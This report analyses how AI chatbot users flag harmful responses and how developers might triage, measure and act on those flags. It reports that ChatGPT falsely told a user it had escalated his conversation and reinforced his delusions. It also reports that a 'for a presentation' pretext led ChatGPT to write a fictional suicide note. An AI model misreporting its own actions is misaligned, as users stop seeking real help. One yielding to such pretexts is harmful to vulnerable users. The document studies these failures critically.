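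Psychological treatment can also raise anxiety as part of how it works. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a review, describes a 2016 trial by Enander and colleagues of an online therapy for people preoccupied with flaws in their appearance. Early in the trial, 32% of the therapy group reported mild problems such as increased anxiety, compared with 13% of a group that received supportive therapy. After three months the problems had passed for all but four people. Two of those four were sleeping badly because of anxiety from the exposure exercises, in which people deliberately face what they fear. People who had such problems were as likely to benefit from treatment as those who didn't. A chatbot that led users through these exercises would attract "made me anxious" flags even when it was working as intended.

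Listing "made me anxious" as a reason might even suggest the feeling to users. When Humphreys and colleagues asked whether apps should list possible side effects, some participants worried that users who read the list would come to believe they had them. A menu of reasons could have a milder version of this effect. Among participants with a clear view, though, more favoured telling users about side effects than not, preferably in less frightening language than a medicine leaflet uses.

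Recording feelings also creates a privacy risk. The code "Inaccurate" reveals little about the user, but "made me anxious", stored beside a conversation about panic attacks, records the user's mental state. The conversation may reveal as much on its own, but a code makes the information easy to search. Developers may keep feedback for years, so it would be sensible to delete the feeling code earlier than the rest and not use it for advertising or personalisation. Users have some reason to be wary of companies that study their emotions. In 2014, many were angry to learn that Facebook had altered the news feeds of about 700,000 people to see how their emotional behaviour changed.

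### How chatbot trials count distress

Researchers who test mental health chatbots also have to choose between recording faults and recording feelings. They use the medical term "adverse event", which means something bad that happens to a patient during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that none explicitly defined the term and only two described a formal process for monitoring adverse events.

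One of the two was the Woebot trial, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. Campellone and colleagues, all from the company that makes Woebot, randomly assigned 160 adults to a generative version or a scripted one for two weeks. They looked for adverse events in the conversations and at scheduled assessments, and reported none that was serious or related to the chatbot. They also checked all 2,207 generated responses against rules such as giving no diagnosis or medical advice, and found no violations. If a response followed every rule but left someone feeling worse, the researchers would know only if the person mentioned it in the chat or it came up at an assessment.

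The other was a trial of a chatbot called Therabot, in which clinicians supervised every response. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the adverse events included inappropriate medical advice, and staff had to correct the chatbot 13 times. But according to *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a study of a different therapy chatbot, the Therabot trial had no adverse events. The two papers may define the term differently, with one counting faulty responses as adverse events and the other counting only harm to participants.

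*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) describes a two-week test with 125 adults in which a classifier scanned participants' messages for signs of harm to themselves, to others or from others. It raised ten alerts, and clinicians who read each transcript decided that none required a phone call. If the chatbot had made a participant anxious but the participant had mentioned nothing dangerous, the classifier would not have raised an alert.

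A few definitions include feelings. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* defines an adverse event as any unintended deterioration in a participant's mental state, including heightened anxiety. The researchers used a psychiatric rating scale before and after the programme, and a facilitator who attended every session could alert the patient's psychiatrist.

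The definition closest to "made me anxious" comes from outside mental health. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention* describes a planned trial of an AI tool that gives information to surgery patients. The investigators will record increased anxiety or distress as a possible effect of the tool, along with misunderstood information and delays in seeing a doctor. If they suspect the tool's content caused the problem, they may suspend the relevant function and revise the material.

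In the student study, *Breaking Barriers*, no participant reported feeling worse because of the chatbot. A reason code would collect much the same self-report and have the same weakness, since people must first connect the feeling to the chatbot. Trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to be harmed. Five studies in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues excluded people on the basis of suicidal thoughts, as did Graupensperger's test.

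Low counts of distress are therefore weak evidence that chatbots rarely cause it. Many trials publish no count at all. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a study in which only 26% of digital mental health trials reported adverse events in their main results paper. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* points out that the field still has no agreed way to identify and report adverse events, so a developer who wanted to add a feeling-based code could not take a standard definition from this research.

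### What to do with a feeling-based flag

Asking about feelings in a second question would be safer than adding them to the main list, where users could choose "made me anxious" instead of a more specific code such as "Inaccurate". The form could first ask what was wrong, with "Not sure" among the answers, and then ask how the response affected the user.

When a user picks "made me anxious", a short follow-up could ask whether the response seemed wrong, right but frightening, or harsh. Facebook's form also asked about intensity, with questions such as "How afraid are you?", according to talk notes in Birdhouse's *Compassion in Social Media* (2013). The user's replies help sort the flags, but they don't show whether the response was harmful. The weightlifter in the table may well believe the false alarm, so someone still has to check the medical advice.

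Any offer of support should appear whether or not the user finishes the form. Bejar recommends this for teenagers on social media, and participants in the research by Humphreys and colleagues thought that trying and failing to complain could leave a struggling person worse off than doing nothing. But the support has to suit the conversation. A breathing exercise would be a dangerous reply to someone who is anxious because the assistant correctly told them to call an ambulance. Facebook's form reassured users with lines such as "It makes sense that you are feeling afraid," which would be a bad thing to tell someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that the neighbours are poisoning them.

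A trial of an online grief programme, *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, shows how a team can take distress seriously without assuming that the content was bad. One participant rushed through all the modules, against the researchers' advice, and became more distressed. The team recorded an adverse event with a possible link to the programme, and a psychotherapist phoned to discuss ways to relieve the stress, such as taking a break. The distress eased and the participant stayed in the trial. The developer of a general assistant with millions of users cannot offer everyone such a call, but it can record the distress, offer help and look for the cause before changing the answer.

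Developers will learn more from many of these flags together than from any one of them. If the share of conversations about sleep flagged "made me anxious" triples after a model update, reviewers should read a sample, even if no single conversation looks alarming. They should compare similar kinds of conversation, since warnings to seek urgent care will always frighten more people than recipes do. Comparisons between groups of users are riskier. Pacific Standard's *Friends With Benefits* reports that the Yale researchers found boys less willing than girls to disclose their feelings on Facebook, so fewer flags from boys would not mean that boys were less distressed. Developers also have to keep the flag's wording the same, because a change as small as Facebook's addition of "It's" could bring in extra flags and lead them to think the model had become more upsetting.

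A flag based on a feeling should not automatically count against the response in training or block similar answers. A reviewer who finds the ambulance advice correct may still see something to improve, such as a missing emergency number or a warning repeated five times. The developer can fix those problems and keep the warning.

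## Which flags get a human review, and what happens next?

A reviewer needs several minutes to read a conversation about chest pain closely enough to keep the warning and improve the rest. A developer that receives thousands of flags a day cannot give each one that much time, so it has to decide which flags a person reads and in what order, and leave the rest to software.

Companies have published little about how they choose which flags get a human review. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it aims to review user reports "as quickly as possible", but it sets no deadline and says only that its team "may review" flagged content.

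### From the tap to the reply

In the case of the warfarin user whom an assistant told to take ibuprofen, software would first remove duplicates and spam. If the user taps twice or flags three messages in the same chat, the system can combine the flags into one case as long as it keeps every comment. If fifty people flag the same advice about ibuprofen, the system should group their flags and keep the count, because the developer needs to fix the problem only once but the count is evidence of how common it is.

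The flag then gets a severity score based on how bad the injury could be, how likely it is and whether somebody is in danger now. The reason code alone is a poor guide to severity, since this user may well have picked "Inaccurate". A comment that mentions bleeding should raise the score whatever the code.

An automated classifier can then assess the exchange as well, and may detect that it concerns two medicines even if the user left no comment. It would be safest to let the classifier move a flag up the queue but never discard one, because users notice some harm that classifiers miss.

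The system then routes the flag to a team, ideally one with someone who understands drug interactions. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes OpenAI's description of how it handles a different problem, users who are planning to harm others. When the company detects such users, it sends their conversations to "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained on its policies can take action. This process starts with OpenAI's own detection, and the company has not described an equivalent for dangerous medical advice that a user flags.

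Finally, a reviewer decides whether the response was harmful, the developer acts on that decision, and someone may reply to the user. The table separates what the companies have documented from what outsiders can only infer.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and spam | Anthropic and OpenAI may act against people who misuse reporting | Software merges repeated flags |
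| Score severity | OpenAI weighs severity when it chooses a penalty | Severity also decides the order of the queue |
| Add a classifier's opinion | OpenAI uses classifiers to find violations | Reviewers of user flags see the classifier's result |
| Route | OpenAI has a special route for detected plans to harm others | Flags about bad answers go to separate teams |
| Review | Automated systems and a trained team review reports at OpenAI | Staff read only some of the flags |
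| Act | OpenAI lists penalties such as closing accounts | Staff also use flags to repair the model |
| Reply | OpenAI tells people about enforcement "as appropriate" | Most people who flag a bad answer hear nothing |

### Why most safety flags may be mistaken

Because harmful conversations are rare, most of the flags reviewers receive can be false even if users seldom flag by mistake. Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations in a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. If users flag 1% of the harmful ones, they produce 10 true flags. If they also send a safety flag by mistake in 0.01% of the other 999,000, they add about 100 false flags. Reviewers then receive about 110 flags, and precision is roughly 9%.

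These users are a hundred times more likely to flag a harmful conversation than a harmless one. Ten of every eleven flags are still mistaken, because harmless conversations are far more common.

If users flagged 5% of the harmful conversations, there would be 50 true flags among about 150, and precision would rise to 33%. A control that more people notice could therefore make reviewers' work more productive as well as reveal more harm. But this assumes that the number of mistaken flags stays the same. If a bigger button multiplied both kinds by five, precision would still be 9% and reviewers would have five times as much to read. (The 1% is only a placeholder, as direct evidence on reporting rates is thin.)

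Precision also falls as an assistant improves. If the developer cut the number of harmful conversations from 1,000 to 100 and users behaved as before, only about one flag in 101 would be true. A manager who judged the reporting channel by its precision might close it just after harmful conversations had fallen by 90%.

A classifier can help sort the flags. Suppose it marks 80% of the true flags and 10% of the mistaken ones as urgent. The urgent pile contains 8 true flags and 10 mistaken ones, a precision of 44%, and reviewers can read it in an afternoon. The other two true flags are in a pile of about 92. If nobody ever reads that pile, they will be missed, so it makes sense to read at least a random sample.

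### How backlogs form

At the same rates, an assistant with a billion conversations a week would receive about 110,000 safety flags. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 18,000 hours, or the full working week of about 460 people.

A large company could afford to hire enough readers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to summarise what the user wanted and rate several versions of the answer from one to seven, partly to make ChatGPT flatter users less and use fewer emojis. This is routine work on model quality rather than a review of flagged conversations. Someone who judges tone well may also know nothing about warfarin, so hiring enough readers would solve only part of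 the problem.

A backlog forms whenever flags arrive faster than reviewers close them. If 1,200 flags arrive each day and reviewers close 1,000, 6,000 are waiting after 30 days. A team that reviews them in order of arrival would then take six days to reach a new report that the assistant had encouraged someone's suicide.

Sorting by severity brings that report to the front, but the flags at the back may never be reviewed if new ones keep arriving ahead of them. Some of those flags may be serious, because the scores can be wrong. A polite answer with the wrong dose, flagged as "Inaccurate" without a comment, could easily get a low score. The developer can raise a flag's priority as it ages, or set aside some of each reviewer's day for old flags.

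### One severe report, or too many of the same kind

A review trigger takes some of these decisions away from whoever is managing the queue that day. The simplest trigger requires a person to review every flag that alleges a severe harm, such as a death, a serious injury, encouragement of suicide or the sexual abuse of a child. At a precision of 9%, a reviewer reads about eleven flags to find one true case. That is worth doing when somebody may be in danger, but it is probably a poor use of time for complaints about rudeness. The list of severe harms has to stay short, because a list that covers half the flags leaves reviewers with much the same queue as before.

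A flag count that reaches a set threshold can also trigger a human review. If users normally send four flags a week about medicines, chance alone will produce ten or more in about one week in 120, assuming the flags are independent. Ten is therefore a reasonable threshold for one subject, but a developer that watches 50 such subjects should expect a false alarm every two or three weeks.

The threshold also has to rise as the product grows. If the number of users doubles and eight flags a week become normal, the count will reach ten in more than a quarter of weeks, even though the model has not changed. With a fixed threshold, reviewers will have to look for a fault so often that they may stop taking the threshold seriously.

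Counting flags can miss problems that nobody has thought to count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some users. No threshold for "Inaccurate" or "Offensive" flags would have caught this, because the people writing were describing something they found wonderful. To notice a new kind of harm early, someone needs to read the comments under "Other", and the messages that arrive by other routes, with no category in mind.

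### The proportional reporting ratio

A developer can also watch for a reason code that makes up an unusual share of flags. Drug regulators do something similar because they receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many patients never reported theirs. If rashes make up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others, regulators investigate.

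The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which the MHRA applies to Yellow Card reports, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. To use it for an assistant, the developer sorts flags into a two-by-two table. Suppose a new model has received 1,000 flags of all kinds, and older models have received 10,000.

| | Safety flags | Other flags | All flags |
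|---|---|---|---|
| New model | a = 30 | b = 970 | a + b = 1,000 |
| Older models | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | c + d = 10,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)) = (30/1,000) / (100/10,000) = 3

Safety flags make up 3% of the flags about the new model and 1% of those about the older ones.

A ratio of 3 could still be luck. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a study of drugs that cause serious skin reactions, counts a result as a signal only if it passes four tests. The ratio must be at least 2, and there must be at least three cases. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce if the drug made no difference, must be at least 4. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, must be above 1. The study calculates the interval as follows:

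interval = exp(ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d)))

For the new model, the square root is about 0.21, the interval runs from 2.0 to 4.5, and chi-squared is about 31. The result passes all four tests, three of them easily, but the ratio is not far above the minimum.

If the developer had looked a few days after launch, it might have had 3 safety flags among 100. The ratio would again be 3, but the interval would run from just under 1 to about 9 and chi-squared would be slightly below 4, so this would not yet count as a signal. A single severe report in those first days would still need a review, which is one reason to use several triggers together.

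A developer that checks every reason code on every subject will also find some signals by chance. Eight codes and 50 subjects make 400 comparisons, so a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would produce about 20 false alarms. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which used Japanese reports about antibiotics, addresses this by adding the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The correction limits the share of signals that are false by requiring stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

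The ratio is a good reason for a developer to read the 30 conversations, but even a strong signal does not show that the new model is three times as dangerous. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, a study of brain tumour drugs, treats such results as hypotheses, not as measures of absolute risk or cause.

### When under-reporting cancels out

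The ratio is attractive because it can survive a great deal of under-reporting. If users flag the same fraction, r, of harmful responses and of other faulty responses, then r appears in both the top and the bottom of the share and disappears:

(r × harmful) / (r × harmful + r × other faults) = harmful / (harmful + other faults)

The comparison between models is still fair even if their users flag different fractions of problems. For example, people who try a new model may be keen to give feedback and flag 4% of problems, while users of the older models flag 2%.

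But people probably do not flag every kind of problem equally often. Suppose they flag 1% of harmful responses and 5% of other faults, whichever model they use. The 30 safety flags then represent 3,000 harmful responses, and the 970 other flags represent 19,400 other faults. For the older models, the figures are 10,000 and 198,000. If people had flagged every problem, the ratio would have been 2.8, so the developer's figure of 3 is slightly too high but close enough to act on.

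A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, removes that error. The Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Foundation uses it, and its formula is (a × d) / (b × c). It gives about 3.1 for both the flags and the underlying faults, because each reporting rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Both measures still require the two groups of users to have the same preference for reporting one kind of problem over another.

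Publicity can break that condition. Suppose the new model is as safe as the older ones and would normally attract 10 safety flags and 990 other flags. A newspaper then reports that the model gave somebody poisonous advice, and worried users become three times as likely to flag harm. The developer now has 30 safety flags out of 1,020. The ratio is 2.9, almost the same as for a model with a real problem. If the story had been about chatbots in general and had affected users of every model equally, the increase would have cancelled out of the ratio.

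Comparing the dates of the flags with the dates of news coverage can reveal this effect, but it cannot rule out that a newspaper picked up the story because the model really was worse. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers would be more convincing, because publicity cannot change the result.

Complaints unrelated to safety can also move the ratio. If the developer fixes an irritating tone and other flags fall from 990 to 495, the 10 safety flags become about 2% of the total, and the ratio roughly doubles with no new harm. It is more dangerous when unrelated complaints hide an increase in harm. If slow servers bring in about 2,000 extra complaints in the week that a model becomes more harmful, 30 safety flags are only about 1% of 3,000, and the ratio stays near 1 even though safety flags have tripled.

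AI developers can partly avoid this because they know how many conversations each model has had, whereas drug regulators often do not know how many people took a drug. The number of safety flags per million conversations will not change when users complain about slow servers. It will rise if users become more likely to flag everything, for example after a redesign, but the proportional ratio handles that case well. It makes sense to calculate both and look more closely when they give conflicting results.

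### False and coordinated flags

Most incorrect flags are presumably honest mistakes, but some may be deliberate. A group that wants an assistant to stop giving a particular political answer might ask its members to flag it.

Such a campaign is harder to run against an assistant than against a social media post. Thousands of people can report the same post, but an ordinary chat is visible only to the person who had it, so each participant has to get the answer in their own chat before flagging it. Shared conversations and custom GPTs are easier targets because one link can reach a whole group.

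A review trigger based on the number of flags is the easiest to set off. If the threshold is ten, eleven friends can force a review of a harmless subject. Counting accounts instead of flags stops one person from doing this alone, and similar wording or a batch of new accounts may reveal a larger group. Timing is weaker evidence of coordination, since a bad model update also produces many flags within an hour. Flags from a real failure will usually come from established accounts and varied conversations.

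The conversation that arrives with the flag helps too. A reviewer can see if the user told the assistant to repeat an insult and then flagged the insult. But a staged conversation can still reveal a fault. When CCDH tested OpenAI's reporting form, its researchers sometimes wrote "This is for a presentation" to get ChatGPT to comply, and ChatGPT went on to produce a fictional suicide note. A reviewer might call the prompt manipulation, but a real 13-year-old could type the same words. The reviewer should judge whether the answer was acceptable, whatever the motive of the person who flagged it.

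Anthropic's rule against unfounded notices applies only to people who "frequently" submit notices that are "manifestly" unfounded. Both conditions are important because a company that punished people for being wrong would soon lose most of its reporters. In the invented example above, ten of eleven safety flags were mistaken. The policy refers to notices, so it is unclear whether it covers a thumbs-down.

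Refusing all further notices from a person who has sent twenty silly reports could mean missing a valid one. A developer could instead stop counting that person's flags towards its thresholds but still check any that allege severe harm. This would remove most of the influence a flagging campaign could gain.

### What is known about reviews at OpenAI

CCDH submitted its 20 reports separately on 17 September 2025, choosing "Violence and self-harm" each time, with suicide or eating disorders as the specific category. It received only one reply, seven days later, which according to CCDH did not address the harmful responses or offer any next steps.

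That is poor service for someone who appears to be a 13-year-old reporting advice about suicide. But CCDH measured replies, and its researchers could not see whether anyone at OpenAI had read the reports. All 20 responses came from two conversations, so a system that merges duplicates might have treated them as one or two cases, which would make a single reply less surprising. Even so, OpenAI should have explained which reports the reply covered. CCDH could have better tested whether the reports led to a fix by asking ChatGPT the same questions a month later.

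The case of Allan Brooks suggests that user reports may not reach the right team. ChatGPT had reinforced Brooks's delusions in a very long series of chats, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied in full. According to Fortune (2025), Adler found that Brooks's reports to OpenAI's support desk drew largely generic replies and that staff did not escalate them to the Trust and Safety team. ChatGPT also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. Users who complain to the chatbot itself, as some of the eBay participants expected to do, may therefore believe that a person will look into the problem. An assistant that cannot submit reports should direct the user to the reporting control.

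More is known about a case that OpenAI's own software picked out. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in British Columbia, for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). About a dozen employees examined the messages, and some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI's leaders decided against it because they thought the case did not meet the company's standard of "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, according to the authorities.

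The alert in this case reached people who read the messages but disagreed about what to do. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for telling the police. OpenAI was referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer many more, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy and the company pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

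OpenAI now says it would refer the same account to the police. Companies face a similar but less dramatic problem when a user flags dangerous advice. Unless somebody has set a standard beforehand, reviewers may agree that an answer was bad and still not know whether it was bad enough to withdraw a feature.

### What a flag can become

A confirmed flag stays useful longest as a test case. The developer saves the conversation up to the harmful response, removes personal details and gives it to every new version of the model. For the warfarin flag, the model would pass if it warned about bleeding and suggested asking a pharmacist about other painkillers.

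First, the developer has to reproduce the failure, which is why Anthropic asks people who email about safety issues for enough detail to replicate them. An assistant can answer the same question differently each time. If it leaves out the warning in one answer in 20, a reviewer who tries the question ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the problem. After 60 tries, that chance falls to about 5%. A reviewer who gives up after two or three good answers will often wrongly conclude that the user was mistaken or that somebody has already fixed the fault.

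A good test set also includes variations, such as a user who takes a different blood thinner or mentions it ten messages earlier. Otherwise the developer may fix one sentence without fixing the underlying fault. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its reporting instructions whether flagged conversations become tests for later models.

A flag can also become training data. In Project Lily, for example, people compared several possible answers and scored each. Training directly on unreviewed safety flags would be much riskier, because at a precision of 9%, the developer would mostly teach the model to avoid good answers. Training on ratings has problems too, because users like some harmful responses. The developer should also keep its test conversations out of the training data, since a model that has learned the answer to one question may still fail on a similar one.

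When several flags share a cause, adding a rule may be quicker than retraining. For example, the developer could instruct the assistant to ask about other medicines before it recommends a painkiller. The developer then needs to test the assistant on harmless questions too, because users will soon flag it if it asks for a full medical history before explaining what ibuprofen is.

Acting against an account makes sense only when its user has misused the service. OpenAI first considers the law, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. Users can appeal by email or through support. Deactivating an account may not keep a person off the service. OpenAI deactivated Van Rootselaar's account in 2025, but according to OPB she opened a second one and kept talking to ChatGPT.

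## How often do users flag harmful responses?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published what share of harmful responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users flag. Calculating that share would require a count of all harmful responses, including those nobody flagged. The closest public evidence comes from a chatbot that Meta put online in 2022. Its users flagged roughly 4 to 9% of the messages that independent reviewers would have called inappropriate.

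Most published figures are flag frequencies, which divide the number of flags by all messages, conversations or users. A flag frequency alone doesn't give the reporting rate, which is the share of harmful responses that users flag. If users flag 0.1% of an assistant's responses as harmful, and all of those flags are correct, the reporting rate could be 50% or 2%, depending on whether 0.2% or 5% of the responses are harmful.

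The choice of denominator also affects how common feedback looks. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the feedback on Meta's chatbot in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Users rated about 4.5% of its messages, but 19% of conversations contained a rating and 31% of users gave at least one. Because all three figures describe the same ratings, a company or a critic could quote whichever one suited their argument.

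### BlenderBot 3

Meta launched the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a research demo that could chat about any subject. Only adults in the United States could use it, and they had to accept that it might say untrue or offensive things and agree not to provoke it deliberately. Users who gave a message a thumbs-down could mark it as off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or "other".

Within days, Meta published how often people had used each code. The technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), covers early conversations with a larger and a smaller version of the model. Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), includes a later note, dated 8 August, with figures for 260,000 messages. Xu and colleagues later covered the period up to 17 November.

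| Data | Chatbot messages | Inappropriate | Nonsensical | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, smaller model | 15,088 | 0.04% | 1.25% | 1.49% |
| Early, larger model | 9,197 | 0.16% | 1.10% | 1.15% |
| Note of 8 August | 260,000 | 0.11% | 1.36% | 1.00% |
| 5 August to 17 November | 2,762,243 | 0.10% | 1.04% | 0.85% |

In every row, people flagged the chatbot far more often for making no sense than for being offensive. In the early data, the larger model was flagged as offensive at four times the rate of the smaller one, but those rates represent only about 15 flags and 6 flags. According to the technical report, Meta collected the two sets at different times, so they may not be comparable.

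The announcement mistakenly gave 1.1% as the share of "users" who flagged responses as incorrect or nonsensical, whereas the technical report gives it as a share of messages. The mistake implies that only about one person in 90 had complained, but a quarter of participants had given some kind of feedback by 8 August.

Xu and colleagues also collected the data needed to estimate a reporting rate, which none of these percentages measures. They paid online crowdworkers to judge a sample of the chatbot's messages, with three people judging each message and the majority deciding. The crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the messages inappropriate, about eleven times the share that users had flagged.

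Some of the users' flags were also doubtful. When crowdworkers judged the 2,272 messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, they rated 45.8% of them "good". Precision was therefore 54% at most, since some of the remaining messages may have been bad for another reason, such as making no sense. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a rough reporting rate:

reporting rate = safety flags × precision ÷ harmful responses = 2,272 × 0.54 ÷ 30,400 ≈ 4%

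The 30,400 messages are 1.1% of the chatbot's total. The paper's flag count does not quite match its stated percentage, and using the percentage instead raises the reporting rate to 5%. If the users were always right and the crowdworkers were too lenient, the rate would be 7 to 9%.

The flags were still informative. Crowdworkers judged 54% of messages flagged as inappropriate to be bad, compared with 17.5% of messages with no feedback. Earlier in the demo, crowdworkers had agreed with 79% of users' dislikes, but in that test only one of three reviewers had to object for it to count as agreement. Both reporting rate and precision therefore depend on how strict the reviewers are.

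### The same flag frequency with four times the harm

Xu and colleagues also separated ordinary conversations from adversarial ones. They called a conversation adversarial if Meta's safety classifier had marked more than 5% of its messages, often because the user was sending abuse or trying to make the chatbot say something offensive. About a quarter of conversations were adversarial.

| | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
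|---|---|---|
| Messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |
| Flagged messages that crowdworkers judged bad | 56% | 50% |
| Implied reporting rate | 9% | 2% |

Inappropriate messages were four times as common in the adversarial conversations, but users flagged almost exactly the same share of messages in both groups. A developer who tracked only the flag rate would have concluded that the chatbot behaved equally well in both. The rates were probably similar because users who deliberately provoke a chatbot into an insult don't want to complain when they succeed.

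The 9% may be the better guide for an assistant that people mostly use in good faith, but it is also a rough figure. The crowdworkers' estimate appears to rest on about 6,000 messages, of which fewer than 70 were inappropriate, and each of the two groups had only some of those. If every flag in ordinary conversations was correct, the reporting rate in those conversations was about 17%.

People probably flag less on a modern assistant than they did on BlenderBot 3. Meta presented the demo as research and invited people to help improve it. Users had come to chat and could easily stop to press a button, whereas someone asking ChatGPT about a sore knee wants to get on with their day. The BlenderBot 3 figures also cover only people who agreed to share their data.

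The harm was also different, because "inappropriate" meant rude or offensive, which most people recognise at once. BlenderBot 3 had no feedback option for dangerous advice, so a user who noticed a wrong dose would probably have chosen "nonsensical". Users who missed the error would not have flagged it. Meta's safety classifier had already replaced the responses it classified as unsafe, so the only unsafe responses users saw were those it had missed. These may have been harder to recognise, although some were presumably crude enough for anyone to notice.

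### Ratings on newer assistants

The most precise recent figure comes from a coding assistant that Google built for its own staff. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied how a random sample of 372 developers, each with more than ten requests, used the assistant from 10 March to 11 May 2025. They made roughly 36,000 requests in about 6,300 conversations. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 responses, or 0.6%, and 2% of the conversations contained a rating.

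These were ratings of usefulness, not safety flags, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often harmful responses occurred or how many of them people reported. The researchers also used software to look for praise and frustration in what the developers typed next. It found one or the other after about 8% of requests, nearly all of it frustration. Of the roughly 2,900 responses that drew such a reaction, only 32, or about 1%, also had a rating.

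This is closer to a reporting rate because the denominator is responses that people evidently cared about, but it still measures satisfaction and dissatisfaction, not harm. The software also made mistakes, matching human judgement in 85% of the cases it called negative. A developer who types "this doesn't work, fix it now" may feel they have already given feedback. If people treat dangerous answers the same way, and argue with the assistant instead of pressing the button, their complaints will be in the conversation but not among the flags.

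OpenAI has released a sample of ChatGPT ratings that allows a cruder estimate. Its researchers sampled one in every 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and found about 60,000 rated responses after which the user had sent another message, which scales up to about 600 million ratings. OpenAI's growth figures suggest that people sent perhaps 450 billion messages in that period, which would mean that users rated a little over one in every 1,000 responses.

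The true frequency is probably higher, because the sample leaves out ratings on the last response in a chat, where a disappointed user may give up. Thumbs-up made up 86% of the feedback. By these figures, only about one response in 5,000 or 6,000 received a thumbs-down, and thumbs-down for harm would be rarer still. BlenderBot 3's users gave almost as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, so the mix of ratings on one product is a poor guide to the mix on another.

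Rated conversations are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that people who rate Claude may differ systematically from those who don't, and that a trend in rated conversations may reflect a change in who gives feedback.

Researchers can look for harmful responses in two large public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and read how users reacted, but they cannot learn from these logs how many users would have pressed a safety flag in ChatGPT. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) explains where the conversations came from. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and rank them. A ranking shows which answer the user preferred, so one answer can win even if both are dangerous. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT models in return for their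 conversations.

Some tests of reporting channels don't measure how often people choose to report, because reporting was part of the test. In the eBay study, researchers asked participants to show how they would report a problem. CCDH tested OpenAI's form by reporting all 20 of the harmful responses it had selected, so its reporting rate was 100% by design. To measure the rate, researchers would have to let people come across a harmful response while doing something else and record whether they reported it unprompted. This would be ethically difficult with dangerous medical advice, but a harmless stand-in such as an obviously unsafe recipe might work.

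### What company transparency reports count

OpenAI publishes counts of some user reports because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the accompanying data file lists notices by the type of violation the reporter alleged. The report covers users in the EU during 2025. It includes ChatGPT, custom GPTs, ChatGPT's search feature, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora.

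A count of notices doesn't give the reporting rate or show how many complaints were correct. OpenAI says its reviewers sometimes found a different violation from the one the user alleged, and sometimes found none.

The categories are another obstacle because they concern illegal content and breaches of OpenAI's terms, with no obvious place for the ibuprofen advice to a warfarin user. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers 17 February to 31 December 2024, mentions places in ChatGPT and the GPT Store where users can flag items as potentially illegal or against the terms. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts a thumbs-down with "Safety or Legal concern" among these notices. If it does not, the totals omit flags made through the control that most people would use.

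According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, between January and June 2026. This is the largest safety number that OpenAI displays, but it is not a count of user flags. The company scans images and videos that people upload, so many of the cases may not have involved a complaint from a user.

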